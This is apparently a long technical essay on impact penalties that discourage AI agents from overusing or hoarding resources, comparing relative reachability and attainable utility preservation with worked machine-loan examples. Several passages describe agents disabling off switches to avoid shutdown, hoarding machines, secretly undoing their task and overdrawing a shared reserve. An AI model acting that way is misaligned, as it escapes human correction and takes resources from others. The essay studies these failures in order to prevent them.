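Undoing a transfer can be right in one task and wrong in another. Suppose an agent must find 20 machines for a clinic that has none, and its penalty counts every machine that changes hands because of it. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acts, the clinic's new machines add to the penalty every hour, so the agent has a reason to take them away after collecting its reward. Under BORROW, the same incentive leads the agent to return its 90 machines, as it should.

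The clinic's machines are the point of the task, whereas the borrowed machines are only a means to it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent should undo states that were instrumental to its task, such as the open door, but not the consequences of completing it, such as the intact vase. Task rewards rarely cover all of those consequences, so a penalty can outweigh them by default.

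Krakovna and colleagues suggest using inaction throughout and relying on the task reward to protect the result. The designer would reward the agent at every step when the vase is intact, not only when it rescues the vase. In the clinic example, a penalty of 0.02 per machine-hour is 0.4 an hour for 20 machines, so an hourly reward above 0.4 would stop the agent from taking them back.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects of keeping things as they are. Many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. And because the agent keeps receiving reward after the task is done, it has a new reason to avoid being shut down.

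Vika also suggests restarting the baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. Once the vase is safe, the comparison would be with a world in which the agent did nothing from then on, so the agent would have no reason to put the vase back. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real progress. But if the agent is rewarded while it still holds the 90 machines, they become part of the new baseline, and it no longer has a reason to return them. Vika would therefore also predict the later effects of the agent's situation at each restart and penalize the agent for them, which would give it a reason to return the machines before it collects its reward.

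Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to identify everything that follows from reaching the goal. The agent would have to leave those things alone but could undo anything else. They had no version for tasks without a distinct goal, and concluded that offsetting was still unsolved.

The problem is easier for a resource penalty than for a penalty on every kind of side effect. The designer only needs to specify which resources should have a different holder at the end of the task, rather than list all the task's consequences. The penalty would exempt the clinic's 20 machines but still apply to the 90 borrowed ones.

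How long ago the agent took something also matters. Naiff and Goel think an incentive to undo short-term effects may be desirable, but warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions based on them. An owner who lost 90 machines a year ago may have replaced them and rented out the space. Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans over a fixed window and the baseline is inaction from the start of that window. The agent could then lower its penalty by returning something it took within the window, but would have no reason to reverse anything older. The compromise misses effects that appear only after the window closes.

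### Loans that end by themselves

Stepwise inaction has a simpler fault when effects are delayed. Suppose the agent signs an order for 90 machines that will arrive tomorrow. Its stock doesn't change when it signs, and tomorrow the machines will arrive even if it does nothing, so it acquires them without any penalty.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing more. The designer runs one simulation from the state after the agent's action and another from the state in which it did nothing, and penalizes the difference. Only the first simulation includes the delivery, so the agent incurs the penalty when it signs.

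Turner and colleagues give an example in which the penalty depends heavily on when the comparison is made. An agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off switch, and the penalty is based on how much reward it could collect by staying on. With γ at 0.996, that amount is 250 if the agent disables the switch at once and 249 if it waits one step, because it can still disable the switch at the next one. The penalty is therefore only 1. If the simulation continues until the shutdown has happened, the difference is the full 250. In their experiments, a version that compared only one step ahead disabled the switch at the normal penalty weight, while the full version with rollouts did not.

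For loans, the result depends on whether the agent has to end them itself. Suppose the agent can get its 90 machines either on a lease that ends automatically after one hour or on a loan that lasts until it returns them.

| Arrangement | Machine-hours if all goes to plan | Machine-hours if the agent does nothing after taking the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic one-hour lease | 90 | 90 |
| Loan that the agent ends after an hour | 90 | 900 |
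| KEEP | 900 | 900 |

A penalty based on the rollout uses the last column, so it treats the loan like KEEP. This is harsh if the agent always returns what it borrows, but it is also what would happen if the operators switched the agent off. The agent has a reason to prefer the lease, which is safer for the owner too. If it takes the loan anyway, it has no reason to return the machines later, because it has already incurred the penalty for keeping them. (A measure that also counts losses of ability could even penalize it again for the return.)

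The result also depends on which part of the simulation counts. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment. If that moment came after the end of the lease, the penalty for the lease would be 0, however much the agent did with the machines in between. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* instead uses every later step, giving less weight to distant ones. Applied to extra machines, its formula is

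rollout value = (1 − γ) × (S₀ + γS₁ + γ²S₂ + …)

where Sₖ is the agent's extra stock after k steps of doing nothing. With γ at 0.9 and one step an hour, the lease counts as 9 and the open-ended loan as 90.

An agent can turn a loan into something like a lease by arranging the return in advance. If it first books a truck to collect the machines after an hour and then takes them, the simulation includes the truck and the penalty is the same as for the lease. If it books the truck only after taking the machines, it has already incurred the larger penalty. For borrowed machines, this encourages the agent to plan ahead. But Turner pointed out that an agent could use the same trick to undo its task. It could build a device that, at the press of one button, takes the vase off the belt and then puts it back. The agent would earn the reward, and the vase would still break.

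Lindner and colleagues object that inaction rollouts don't let the agent finish what it starts. An agent that jumps can't plan its landing, because the simulation has it do nothing once it is in the air. They suggest simulating other behaviour, such as the agent's current policy. For BORROW, simulating the current policy would include the return and lower the count from 900 machine-hours to 90, but it would leave out the possibility of a shutdown.

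A designer could combine the two simulations, weighting them by the probability q that someone interrupts the agent before it returns the machines. If nobody else returns them, the expected holding is (1 − q) × 90 + q × 900 machine-hours, which is 98.1 when q is 1% and 171 when q is 10%. The designer would have to fix q in advance, because otherwise the agent could lower its penalty by making itself harder to switch off. A pure inaction rollout doesn't have this problem, since it always assumes an interruption.

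Automatic returns and inaction rollouts work only when doing nothing is safe, and sometimes it isn't. If the borrowed machines are running a clinic's ventilation when the lease ends, the patients would be better off if the agent kept the machines. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably leads to a crash. For such tasks, the designer needs a default that keeps the car on the road or the ventilation running, and Lindner and colleagues describe finding one as an open problem.

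## When should resources that cannot be recovered cost more?

The agent in BORROW can return its 90 machines, but not the 100 units of energy it burned. A flat consumption penalty is the same for every unit of energy, whether the sun will replace it by tomorrow or nothing will ever replace it.

Using a durable resource such as a machine consumes almost none of it, so there is almost nothing to recover. Some other resources are used up but then replenished. In *Use and Abuse of the 'Natural Capital' Concept*, Daly (2014) gives the example of a herd of cattle as a stock and its yearly increase as a flow. If a herd of 100 grows by 10 a year, a farmer can take 10 every year and still have 100. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a digital version, in which a team of AI agents shares a pool of credits for online services that resets every day. An agent that empties the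 pool at noon leaves the others with no credits until the next day.

Burning fuel permanently uses up its free energy, the energy that can do work. The total energy stays the same, but it ends up as heat spread through the surroundings, which can't run the machines again. The agent could make new fuel, but only by using up even more free energy from somewhere else. Turner makes this point on his website, TurnTrout, about an AI system that turns the planet into paperclips. Undoing that would take a long time, and nobody could ever recover the free energy.

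Whether a loss seems permanent also depends on how much of the world the designer considers. If a supplier refills the agent's tank, the tank recovers, but the fuel the agent burned is still gone.

### Time, cost and permission

Recovery is often possible but slow or expensive. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classify 536 software tools by whether an AI agent could undo their effects. They set three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must already have the authority to restore it, and nobody outside can have seen the change or acted on it. Whether a deleted file can be recovered may therefore depend on whether the agent made a backup first. Even a backup may not be enough. In one test, another person edited a file after the agent did, and restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased that person's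 work.

An agent that can't restore something exactly may be able to compensate for the loss, for instance by paying a refund. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better planner or a better language model can't reduce the cost of undoing actions already taken. Designers can only change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps. It also makes sense to postpone burning fuel until the agent's plan is approved, because less is wasted if someone cancels the job.

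### Measuring what the agent can no longer reach

Reachability puts the possibility of recovery and the time it takes into one number. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* defines the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the agent's policies. The discount γᵣ is at most 1. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. With γᵣ = 1, the time taken doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

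The paper compares two penalties built from this quantity, both of which need a baseline state for comparison:

unreachability = 1 − R(current; baseline)

relative reachability = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Unreachability depends only on whether and how fast the agent can return to the baseline, while relative reachability depends on every state that the agent could have reached from the baseline and now can't, or can reach only more slowly.

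Suppose a tank is full at level 100, and the agent can always drain it. The possible states are the 101 levels from 0 to 100, and the baseline is the full tank. If the tank permanently loses 10 units, the agent can still reach levels 0 to 90 but not the 10 levels above, so relative reachability is 10/101.

| Change in the tank, without discounting | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
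| Loses 10 units for good | 1 | 0.099 |
| Loses 50 units for good | 1 | 0.495 |
| Loses 50 units, which flow back at 5 an hour | 0 | 0 |

The unreachability penalty reaches its maximum when the agent loses the first of 100 unrecoverable units, so the agent has no reason to save the other 99. The relative reachability penalty increases with each unit lost.

In the last row, the full tank is 10 hourly steps away. With a discount of 0.99 per step, its unreachability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. Discounted relative reachability also depends on how quickly the agent can change the level. If the agent can drain the tank to any level in one step and stop the refill at any point, the penalty is about 0.022, compared with 0.490 when the 50 units never come back.

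The designer has to match the discount to the length of a step. With one-minute steps and the same discount of 0.99, the full tank is 600 steps away and its unreachability is 0.998, almost as high as for a permanent loss.

Reaching a state and returning from it can also take very different amounts of time. The agent might empty the tank in a minute and need a day to refill it. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner penalizes irreversible outcomes too little if its distance measure gives the same value in both directions. Such a measure would put the time to refill the tank at one minute.

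Neither penalty includes the cost of recovery, so a tank that the agent could refill in an hour, but only at great expense, counts as almost fully recoverable. The paper suggests adding a term for such costs.

### The box in the corner

Small grid worlds show the same insensitivity to size. In one called Box, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses 1 point for each move. If it takes the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never move it again. It can still move the box if it takes a slightly longer path and pushes the box to the right.

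Under all three baselines, the agent took the short path and trapped the box when the penalty was unreachability, but behaved near-optimally when it was relative reachability. Unreachability failed because the agent ends up on the far side of the box whichever way it pushes, so it can never restore the exact starting state. The penalty is therefore 1 on either path, and the agent takes the shorter one.

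On the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Krakovna said this could look like a quirk of one small environment, but she thought it pointed to something important. A box against a wall has lost some of its freedom of movement and a box in a corner has lost all of it, but a measure that only compares the world with its starting state does not distinguish the two.

A later experiment by Krakovna and colleagues is closer to resource consumption. The agent had to collect two or three coins, which vanish when collected, and a box blocked the way to each coin. Collecting the coins made it impossible to return to the starting state, so a reward for being able to return had no effect. The agent pushed every box into an irreversible position, as did an agent without that reward. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a reward for keeping future tasks achievable, which gives the same incentives as relative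 reachability when the world is fully predictable. With two boxes, an agent with this reward pushed neither into an irreversible position.

The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. When a neural network estimated the values instead, an average of 0.53 boxes ended up trapped in tests with two boxes and 1.04 in tests with three. Relative reachability is the better measure in principle, but it is hard to compute even with a few boxes.

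### Some tasks require breaking eggs

Forbidding irreversible use altogether would rule out some tasks that people want done. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs, whereas an agent can cross a room without breaking a vase. A rule that the agent must always be able to return to the starting state would block the omelette however much people wanted it.

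The paper responds by weighing the penalty against the task. A good weight is high enough that the agent walks around the vase, but low enough that it still breaks the eggs. Weighing works much better with a measure that is sensitive to size. Suppose a job is worth 50 points, the agent can do it with either 10 or 50 unrecoverable units from the tank, and the penalty applies once at the end.

| Penalty and weight | Score using 10 units | Score using 50 units |
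|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, weight 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Unreachability, weight 100 | −50 | −50 |
| Relative reachability, weight 100 | 40.1 | 0.5 |

Under an unreachability penalty, the agent either refuses the job or has no reason to use fewer resources doing it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this penalty is the same for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire.

Some newer methods for AI agents share this fault. *Learning to Undo* (2025) subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where Φ is an estimate of how reversible an action is. The penalty for an action that nobody can undo is λ, whatever the action's size. *POLAR* (2026) gives each tool call a recoverability score from 0 to 1, with partial credit if the agent can compensate for the effect. Irreversible consumption scores 0, regardless of the amount consumed.

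Relative reachability has a drawback too, because it can't exceed 1. With a weight of 100, emptying the whole tank incurs a penalty of 99 points, so an agent would empty it for any task worth more than that. The designer therefore has to cap the task reward, as Armstrong and Levinstein advised.

Choosing the weight is difficult too. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it while the agent is running, with a formal guarantee on the rate of violations. Another option is to ask a person. By default, Waghmare and Sufi's software requests approval for any tool call whose effects the agent couldn't exactly undo. When they replayed 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack, one version would have asked about 1.6 times per run. Requesting approval is tolerable for deleting files but impractical for an agent that burns a little fuel every second.

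### Weighting consumption by scarcity and recovery

For a single tank that never refills, undiscounted relative reachability is the number of units lost divided by 101, which makes it a consumption penalty of 1/101 per unit. A designer could therefore skip the reachability calculation and penalize consumption directly, with a suitable weight for each resource.

The weights that relative reachability implies aren't always sensible. The last 10 units in the tank count no more than the first 10, although people would probably miss them more. Comparisons between resources are even odder. If an unbroken vase stands next to the tank, there are 202 states, because the vase can be whole or broken at each level of the tank. Breaking it makes half of them unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5, slightly more than for permanently losing half the tank. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*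 suggests giving states different weights and learning those weights from people. Krakovna said on AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about human preferences. For instance, if an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, it matters whether the water was ordinary or special.

Environmental scientists face the same choice of weights when they compare products made from different metals and fuels. van Oers and Guinée (2016), in *The Abiotic Depletion Potential*, explain a widely used answer. The weight of a kilogram of some material is the world's yearly extraction divided by the square of the reserve. They express it relative to antimony, which they chose because it comes first in the alphabet among the elements with complete data. They assume that nothing regenerates. For resources that do recover, a designer can subtract the replenishment:

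penalty = λ Σ wᵢCᵢ, where wᵢ = max(Dᵢ − Gᵢ, 0) / Rᵢ²

Here Cᵢ is the agent's consumption of resource i, Rᵢ is the amount left, Dᵢ is everyone's monthly consumption and Gᵢ is the monthly replenishment. The square comes from multiplying 1/Rᵢ, the share of the remaining stock that one unit represents, by (Dᵢ − Gᵢ)/Rᵢ, the share of the stock that disappears each month.

The table applies this formula to an agent that burns 50 units of energy, with the weight of the scarce reserve set to 1. The agent's own store holds 200 units, and the agent uses 150 a month.

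| Source of the energy | Amount left | Net loss per month | Weight | Penalty for 50 units (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce shared reserve | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| Plentiful shared reserve | 100,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Agent's own store, refilled monthly | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's own store, never refilled | 200 | 150 | 37.5 | 1,875 |

The formula works for the two shared reserves, since it gives the agent a strong reason to save the scarce one and almost none to save the plentiful one. It also works for the refilled store, as long as nobody else could use the energy and refilling it doesn't deplete something else.

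The last row is a mistake if the designer's aim is to protect other people. The store gets an enormous weight only because it is small, even though nobody else depends on it. The designer should use the weight of the reserve that the energy came from, or exempt the store if the agent is already entitled to use up the energy. The high weight makes sense only if the agent will need the energy for something more important later.

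If the weights stay fixed while the agent works, the penalty for burning 900 of the 1,000 scarce units is 900. If the designer updates the weight after every unit and the net monthly loss stays at 100, the penalty is 9,000, because the weight grows a hundredfold as the reserve shrinks to 100. With these updates, the penalty for burning the first 50 units is 53 instead of 50, so the penalty for ordinary use hardly changes. Unlike the relative reachability penalty, this penalty has no upper limit as the reserve approaches zero.

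The designer also has to include everyone's consumption in D. Suppose a reserve gains 5 units an hour and four agents each take 1.5. A weight based on one agent's use would be 0, because each agent takes less than the reserve gains. But together the agents take 6 units an hour, so the reserve shrinks by 1 unit an hour.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of overuse in a simulation. Four copies of the same language model shared an energy reserve, and each was instructed to keep its own electricity running. All three models tested (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) preserved the reserve as long as the group's demand did not exceed the reserve's maximum replenishment rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents' requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the rate, and the reserve fell below its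 most productive level by rounds 5 to 7. As a result, the agents had less electricity later.

This depletion was avoidable, since the researchers calculated that self-interested agents with a discount factor of 0.95 would sustain the reserve. The experiment didn't test a penalty, but its results suggest that one is needed mainly when demand exceeds replenishment, which is also when the weight in the formula rises above 0.

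The speed of recovery can also depend on how much is left, as it does in the simulated reserve. Its replenishment follows a curve that peaks when the reserve is half full, as in many models of fish stocks. If a reserve with room for 100 units gains 5 a round at level 50, it gains 3.2 at both level 80 and level 20. But taking a unit at level 80 speeds up the recovery, while taking one at level 20 slows it down. A designer who measures only the current replenishment would miss this difference.

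Measuring the amount left is harder for real materials. Van Oers and Guinée list several definitions of a reserve, from everything in the Earth's crust to what miners can profitably extract today. Their method uses the total in the crust, because the profitable amount changes with technology and prices. They also reject market prices as a measure of depletion, since prices reflect labour costs and monopoly power as well as scarcity.

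Their method counts a metal as depleted when someone mines it, but they concede that there is no depletion problem as long as the metal remains available in the economy. Copper in a machine, for example, can still be recovered by a later user. The method therefore uses acquisition from nature as a stand-in for consumption. They suggest counting the metal lost from the economy instead, which would be closer to consumption.

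### Why counting losses doesn't discourage hoarding

Under KEEP, the agent ends up with 100 machines instead of 10. It can still do anything it could do with 10, since it can leave the other 90 idle or give them back. No state has become harder for it to reach, so taking the machines adds nothing to the relative reachability penalty. The formula takes a maximum with 0, so states that became easier to reach don't count either. The owner has lost the use of 90 machines, but this loss isn't counted because the measure depends only on what the agent could bring about.

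Turner wrote on TurnTrout that relative reachability doesn't seem to impede instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources.

Acquiring resources can even lower the penalty. If the agent takes a pump that refills the tank at 50 units an hour instead of 5, the discounted unreachability after a loss of 50 units falls from 0.096 to 0.01. If the designer's list of states covers only the agent's own tank, the agent could also make up a permanent loss by taking fuel from a neighbour.

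Weighting consumption by recovery doesn't solve the problem either. Keeping machines doesn't use them up, so there is no consumption of machines to weight, and KEEP still uses 45 fewer units of energy than BORROW. When energy is plentiful or quickly replenished, its weight is close to 0 and the agent gains almost nothing by keeping the machines. When energy is scarce, its weight is high, so the agent gains much more by hoarding machines that save it.

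*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tested whether an agent would disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. In the baseline, the agent did nothing and was shut down. Disabling the switch made more states reachable than in that baseline, so versions of relative reachability that counted only losses didn't penalize it, and the agent disabled the switch. When the penalty counted gains as well, the agent left the switch alone. Attainable utility, which generalizes relative reachability from states to goals, gave the same results. But counting gains can also discourage changes that people want. An agent that repairs a broken generator makes many states reachable again, and would be penalized for all of them.

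## Does attainable utility preservation penalize gaining resources, spending them, or both?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue various goals. The early versions penalize both gaining and spending resources, because either can change what the agent can do. Turner's 2020 revision penalizes only gains. The common summary of AUP as a penalty on gaining power, but not on spending resources, fits only the 2020 revision and the informal idea behind it.

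| Version | Change that counts | Gaining resources | Spending resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 proposal | Any change, for all computable goals | Penalized | Penalized |
| 2019 paper | Any change, for a sample of goals | Penalized | Penalized |
| Test variant in the 2019 paper | Losses only, for the same sample | Free | Penalized |
| 2020 revision | Gains only, for the agent's own goal | Penalized | Free |

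In every version, gaining or spending a resource incurs a penalty only if it changes how well the agent could achieve at least one of the goals that the penalty measures.

### Opportunity cost and power

Turner's 2018 proposal describes two kinds of impact. An agent that devotes a lot of energy to one goal has less left for others, which is an opportunity cost. An agent that becomes better at achieving a wide range of goals gains power. Turner wanted to penalize both, so the formula uses the absolute size of each change:

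penalty = Σ 2^(−ℓ(u)) × |Q_u(inaction) − Q_u(action)|

Q_u is the attainable utility for goal u, the best score the agent could expect on that goal over a fixed number of later steps. The sum covers every goal that a computer could evaluate, with scores from 0 to 1. ℓ(u) is the length of the program for goal u, and goals with shorter programs get more weight. Turner divided the penalty by N times the impact of a small reference action, such as using a little energy to make one paperclip, where N is a budget. If the result is above 1, the agent never takes the action, because its own goal is worth at most 1.

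One of Turner's worked examples involves an opportunity cost. An agent wants a square of floor painted and can paint it by knocking over a bucket. The penalty gives equal weight to four goals: a painted square, an unpainted square, being in a closet and being outside it. Spilling the paint makes an unpainted square impossible, so the penalty is 1/4. With a reference impact of 0.5 and a budget of 1, the scaled penalty is 0.5. The agent still has a net gain of 0.5, so it spills the paint.

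In another example, an agent thinks there is a 95% chance that a person will switch it off, after which it could achieve none of three goals. Disabling the switch would let it achieve all three. The penalty for this gain is 0.95, or 1.9 after scaling, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

Turner also proved a theorem called "no free attainable utility". If an action changes how well the agent could achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other goal. Suppose an action makes a high-scoring observation more likely. Other goals also give that observation a high score, so the action makes them more attainable too. Turner made a similar argument for actions that make the agent's goal less attainable.

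If the penalty covers all computable goals, the theorem shows that any action that helps the agent gets a penalty above zero. That penalty could still be tiny, because the affected goal might have very little weight. A designer who uses only a few auxiliary goals might leave out the affected one. Turner acknowledged that the theorem was not enough to show that AUP meaningfully penalizes every action with a large impact.

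### Why the published version counts gains

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues replaced the sum over all computable goals with a finite set of auxiliary goals chosen by the designer:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

Here R is the task reward, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility for auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a in state s. Raw scores aren't comparable across goals, because multiplying all of a goal's rewards by ten doesn't change how to pursue it. The second formula therefore divides the penalty by the agent's total attainable utility after a no-op.

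Turner and colleagues admitted that penalizing gains seems odd at first, since nobody minds if the agent becomes better at what its designers really want. They penalized gains because people must also remain able to correct the agent. Hiding in a factory leaves the agent with more ability than being switched off would, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Relative reachability likewise did not protect the off switch when it penalized only losses.

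Turner later worked with two colleagues on a more formal account of side effects, *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, which leads to a different treatment of gains. It models a designer who can't state the true goal at first but reveals it later, with a fixed probability p at each step. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing

average reward − (p / (1 − p)) × average over goals of (V(inaction) − V(now))

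where V is the agent's attainable utility for a goal. This formula has no absolute value, so the agent loses reward when it becomes less able to pursue the possible goals and earns more when it becomes better able to pursue them. At p = 0.1, each unit of extra ability adds a ninth of a point per step. An agent with this objective would have a reason to collect machines in case the true goal turned out to require them.

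The result depends on the correction arriving whatever the agent does. The paper warns that in a shared environment, an agent that maximizes its own power may prevent people from correcting it. The same concern led Turner and colleagues to penalize gains.

### The 2020 revision

By 2020, Turner was thinking mainly about very capable agents and had proposed the catastrophic convergence conjecture, under which goals that conflict with human interests tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. If so, an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. Informally, the agent should pursue its goal without becoming more powerful. An agent that makes paperclips, for example, could make production somewhat more efficient, but it shouldn't build lots of factories or copy itself.

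Turner changed the published formula in four ways to bring it closer to this idea:

- The penalty measures the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, because an agent could use subagents or similar tricks to keep its auxiliary scores steady while gaining power.
- It ignores the reward from the current step. Otherwise the agent would incur a penalty for earning any extra reward, even if it didn't become more powerful.
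- It no longer divides by the agent's total attainable utility, which would make the penalty smaller as the agent became more powerful.
- It counts only gains. A cautious agent often has to give up some of its ability to earn reward later, and Turner saw no reason to penalize it for doing so.

The resulting penalty is

λ × max(V(after action) − V(after no-op), 0) / (V(now) − Q(now, no-op))

where V is the most reward the agent could expect to earn for its own goal. The denominator is how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. If it would lose nothing, the agent simply does nothing.

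The third change reflects Turner's view that equal increases in attainable utility don't represent equal increases in power. An agent might raise its score from 0.5 to 0.9 out of 1 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 is a much smaller increase, but would probably require taking power away from people.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out a risk in ignoring the current reward. The penalty doesn't discourage an agent from taking as much reward as it can in a single step, so this version is safe only if that behaviour is safe.

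### The three plans

To apply these versions to FAST, BORROW and KEEP, suppose the only auxiliary goal is the amount of ordinary-mode work the agent could do in the next 10 hours. At the start, the agent's 10 machines could do 100 units of work, using half of its 200 units of energy. An offer of machines lapses if the agent refuses it, and loans continue until the agent ends them. The calculations leave out discounting, the weight λ and all scaling.

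Under FAST, the agent's attainable utility falls from 100 to 50, because it has only 50 units of energy left. Under BORROW, taking 90 machines raises attainable utility from 100 to 200, where it is limited by energy. Running the machines uses 100 units of energy and brings attainable utility back to 100. Returning the 90 machines doesn't change it, because the original 10 can use up the remaining energy on their own.

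Under KEEP, the 90 efficient machines raise attainable utility from 100 to 400, because each can do 2 units of work per unit of energy. The job uses 55 units of energy, which lowers attainable utility to 290.

| What the penalty counts | FAST | BORROW | KEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 50 | 200 | 410 |
| Gains only | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Losses only | 50 | 100 | 110 |

All three rules rank FAST first and KEEP last, though KEEP uses the least energy. KEEP ranks slightly behind BORROW even when only losses are counted. After taking the efficient machines, the agent could do 2 units of work with each unit of energy, so using 55 units of energy reduces its potential work by 110 units.

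FAST's penalty of 50 counts only part of the energy it burns. The agent's energy falls from 200 to 110 in the first three hours, but 10 ordinary machines can use only 100 units in the next 10 hours, so burning those first 90 units adds no penalty. The penalty is 20 in the fourth hour and 30 in the fifth. A designer could make every unit burned count by adding the amount of stored energy as another goal. The theorem guarantees that some such goal exists, but the designer has to think of including it.

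The agent would also incur no penalty for borrowing 90 ordinary machines if it had started with only 100 units of energy, because the machines would not have increased the work it could do. That makes sense if the designer cares only about capacity, but the owner would still lose the use of 90 machines.

Acquiring something can even make an agent less capable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that extra options can't lower the best expected value an agent could attain if the old options remain just as good and the agent gives up nothing to add the new ones. In practice, acquiring resources can take time or provoke a response. If the owner of the machines retaliated by cutting off the agent's energy supply, the agent's attainable utility might fall. The versions that count losses would penalize that fall, but a gains-only version would not.

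### Paying twice for a loan

If the agent borrows the 90 ordinary machines and returns them without using any energy, its attainable utility rises from 100 to 200 and then falls back to 100.

| What the penalty counts | Loan returned unused | Loan kept unused |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 200 | 100 |
| Gains only | 100 | 100 |
| Losses only | 100 | 0 |

Counting all changes in attainable utility penalizes the agent once for gaining the machines and again for giving them up, so the agent has a reason to keep machines it no longer needs. Counting only losses creates the same incentive, while counting only gains makes the agent indifferent between keeping the machines and returning them.

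The double penalty comes from the stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner chose partly to prevent offsetting. He proved that an agent can't lower its total penalty by taking further actions, because each step adds an absolute value to the total.

The published formula divides the penalty by the agent's attainable utility, which makes the penalty for returning the machines smaller. The agent incurs 1λ when it borrows them, since 100 extra units are 100% of what it could do before, and 0.5λ when it returns them, since 100 units are then only half of what it could do. With this scaling, the totals are 0.575λ for FAST, 1.5λ for BORROW and 3.275λ for KEEP, so the order of the plans doesn't change.

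A penalty measured only after a long wait misses gains that end by themselves, such as the automatic one-hour lease on 90 machines. The 2018 proposal avoids this by calculating two penalties for each action and using the larger. The long-term penalty measures attainable utility after the agent has waited out the rest of its plan, and the immediate penalty measures it right after the action. With the lease, the agent could do 190 units of work over ten hours (100 in the first hour and 90 in the next nine), compared with 100 without it, so the immediate penalty is 90. Turner's example of a temporary gain was an agent that temporarily improves itself.

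### When the offer stays open

The 100-point penalty for borrowing machines depends on the offer lapsing if the agent doesn't accept it now. If the offer stays open, an agent that does nothing now can still borrow the machines one step later. With γ at 0.996, the value used in the published experiments, borrowing now is worth 200 and borrowing one step later is worth 199.2. The penalty therefore falls from 100 to 0.8, even though the agent ends up with the same 90 machines.

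The off-switch example in the published paper has the same problem, but an inaction rollout solves it there because the shutdown eventually takes away the option. A rollout doesn't help with an open offer, because the agent can still borrow the machines after nine steps of doing nothing.

Open offers can even reverse the ranking of the three plans. Suppose the efficient machines are available at every hour, whichever plan the agent chooses. The agent's attainable utility then starts at about 400, because it could take the machines at any time, and remains about twice the amount of energy left.

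| Penalty on all changes | FAST | BORROW | KEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers lapse | 50 | 200 | 410 |
| Efficient machines always available | about 300 | about 200 | about 110 |

When the offer is always open, AUP works like a consumption penalty of 2 points per unit of energy, and KEEP ranks first. When offers lapse, the penalty for taking machines dominates and KEEP ranks last. A designer therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether AUP will discourage hoarding, because that also depends on how easily the agent could get the same resources later. For the agent with the cloud computing account, starting its 1,000 machines would add almost nothing to the penalty.

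Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved a general limit of this kind. Suppose the agent can get from one state to another in k₁ steps and back in k₂ steps, with certainty. For any goal that gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, attainable utility in the two states can differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ), where k is the larger of k₁ and k₂

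With γ at 0.996, the limit is 1 if each trip takes a single step and about 9.8 if the longer one takes ten, while the largest possible difference between any two states is 250. AUP therefore penalizes easily reversed actions very lightly. Turner and colleagues consider this a strength, because an agent can move a crate out of its way and put it back later. AUP is just as lenient about a large fleet that the agent can quickly borrow and return, whatever the agent could do with it in the meantime.

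### Can an optimal agent gain power?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a broader version of this problem in response to the 2020 revision. An agent that plans perfectly in a world without chance events already knows which resources it will acquire and how it will use them, so its estimate of how much reward it can earn never changes as it carries out its plan. If gaining power means becoming more able to achieve its goal than it expected, such an agent never gains power.

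Turner replied that he meant power as people ordinarily perceive it. By this definition, an agent that acquires a large amount of money gains power even if it always knew that it would. He tied power to the opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and exploit, and acknowledged that the definition had some strange edge cases. Shah answered that many proposals would work if designers could rely on intuitive concepts, for example by asking an agent to be nice. Turner thought power was more promising because researchers could formalize many of the intuitions about it without describing human values.

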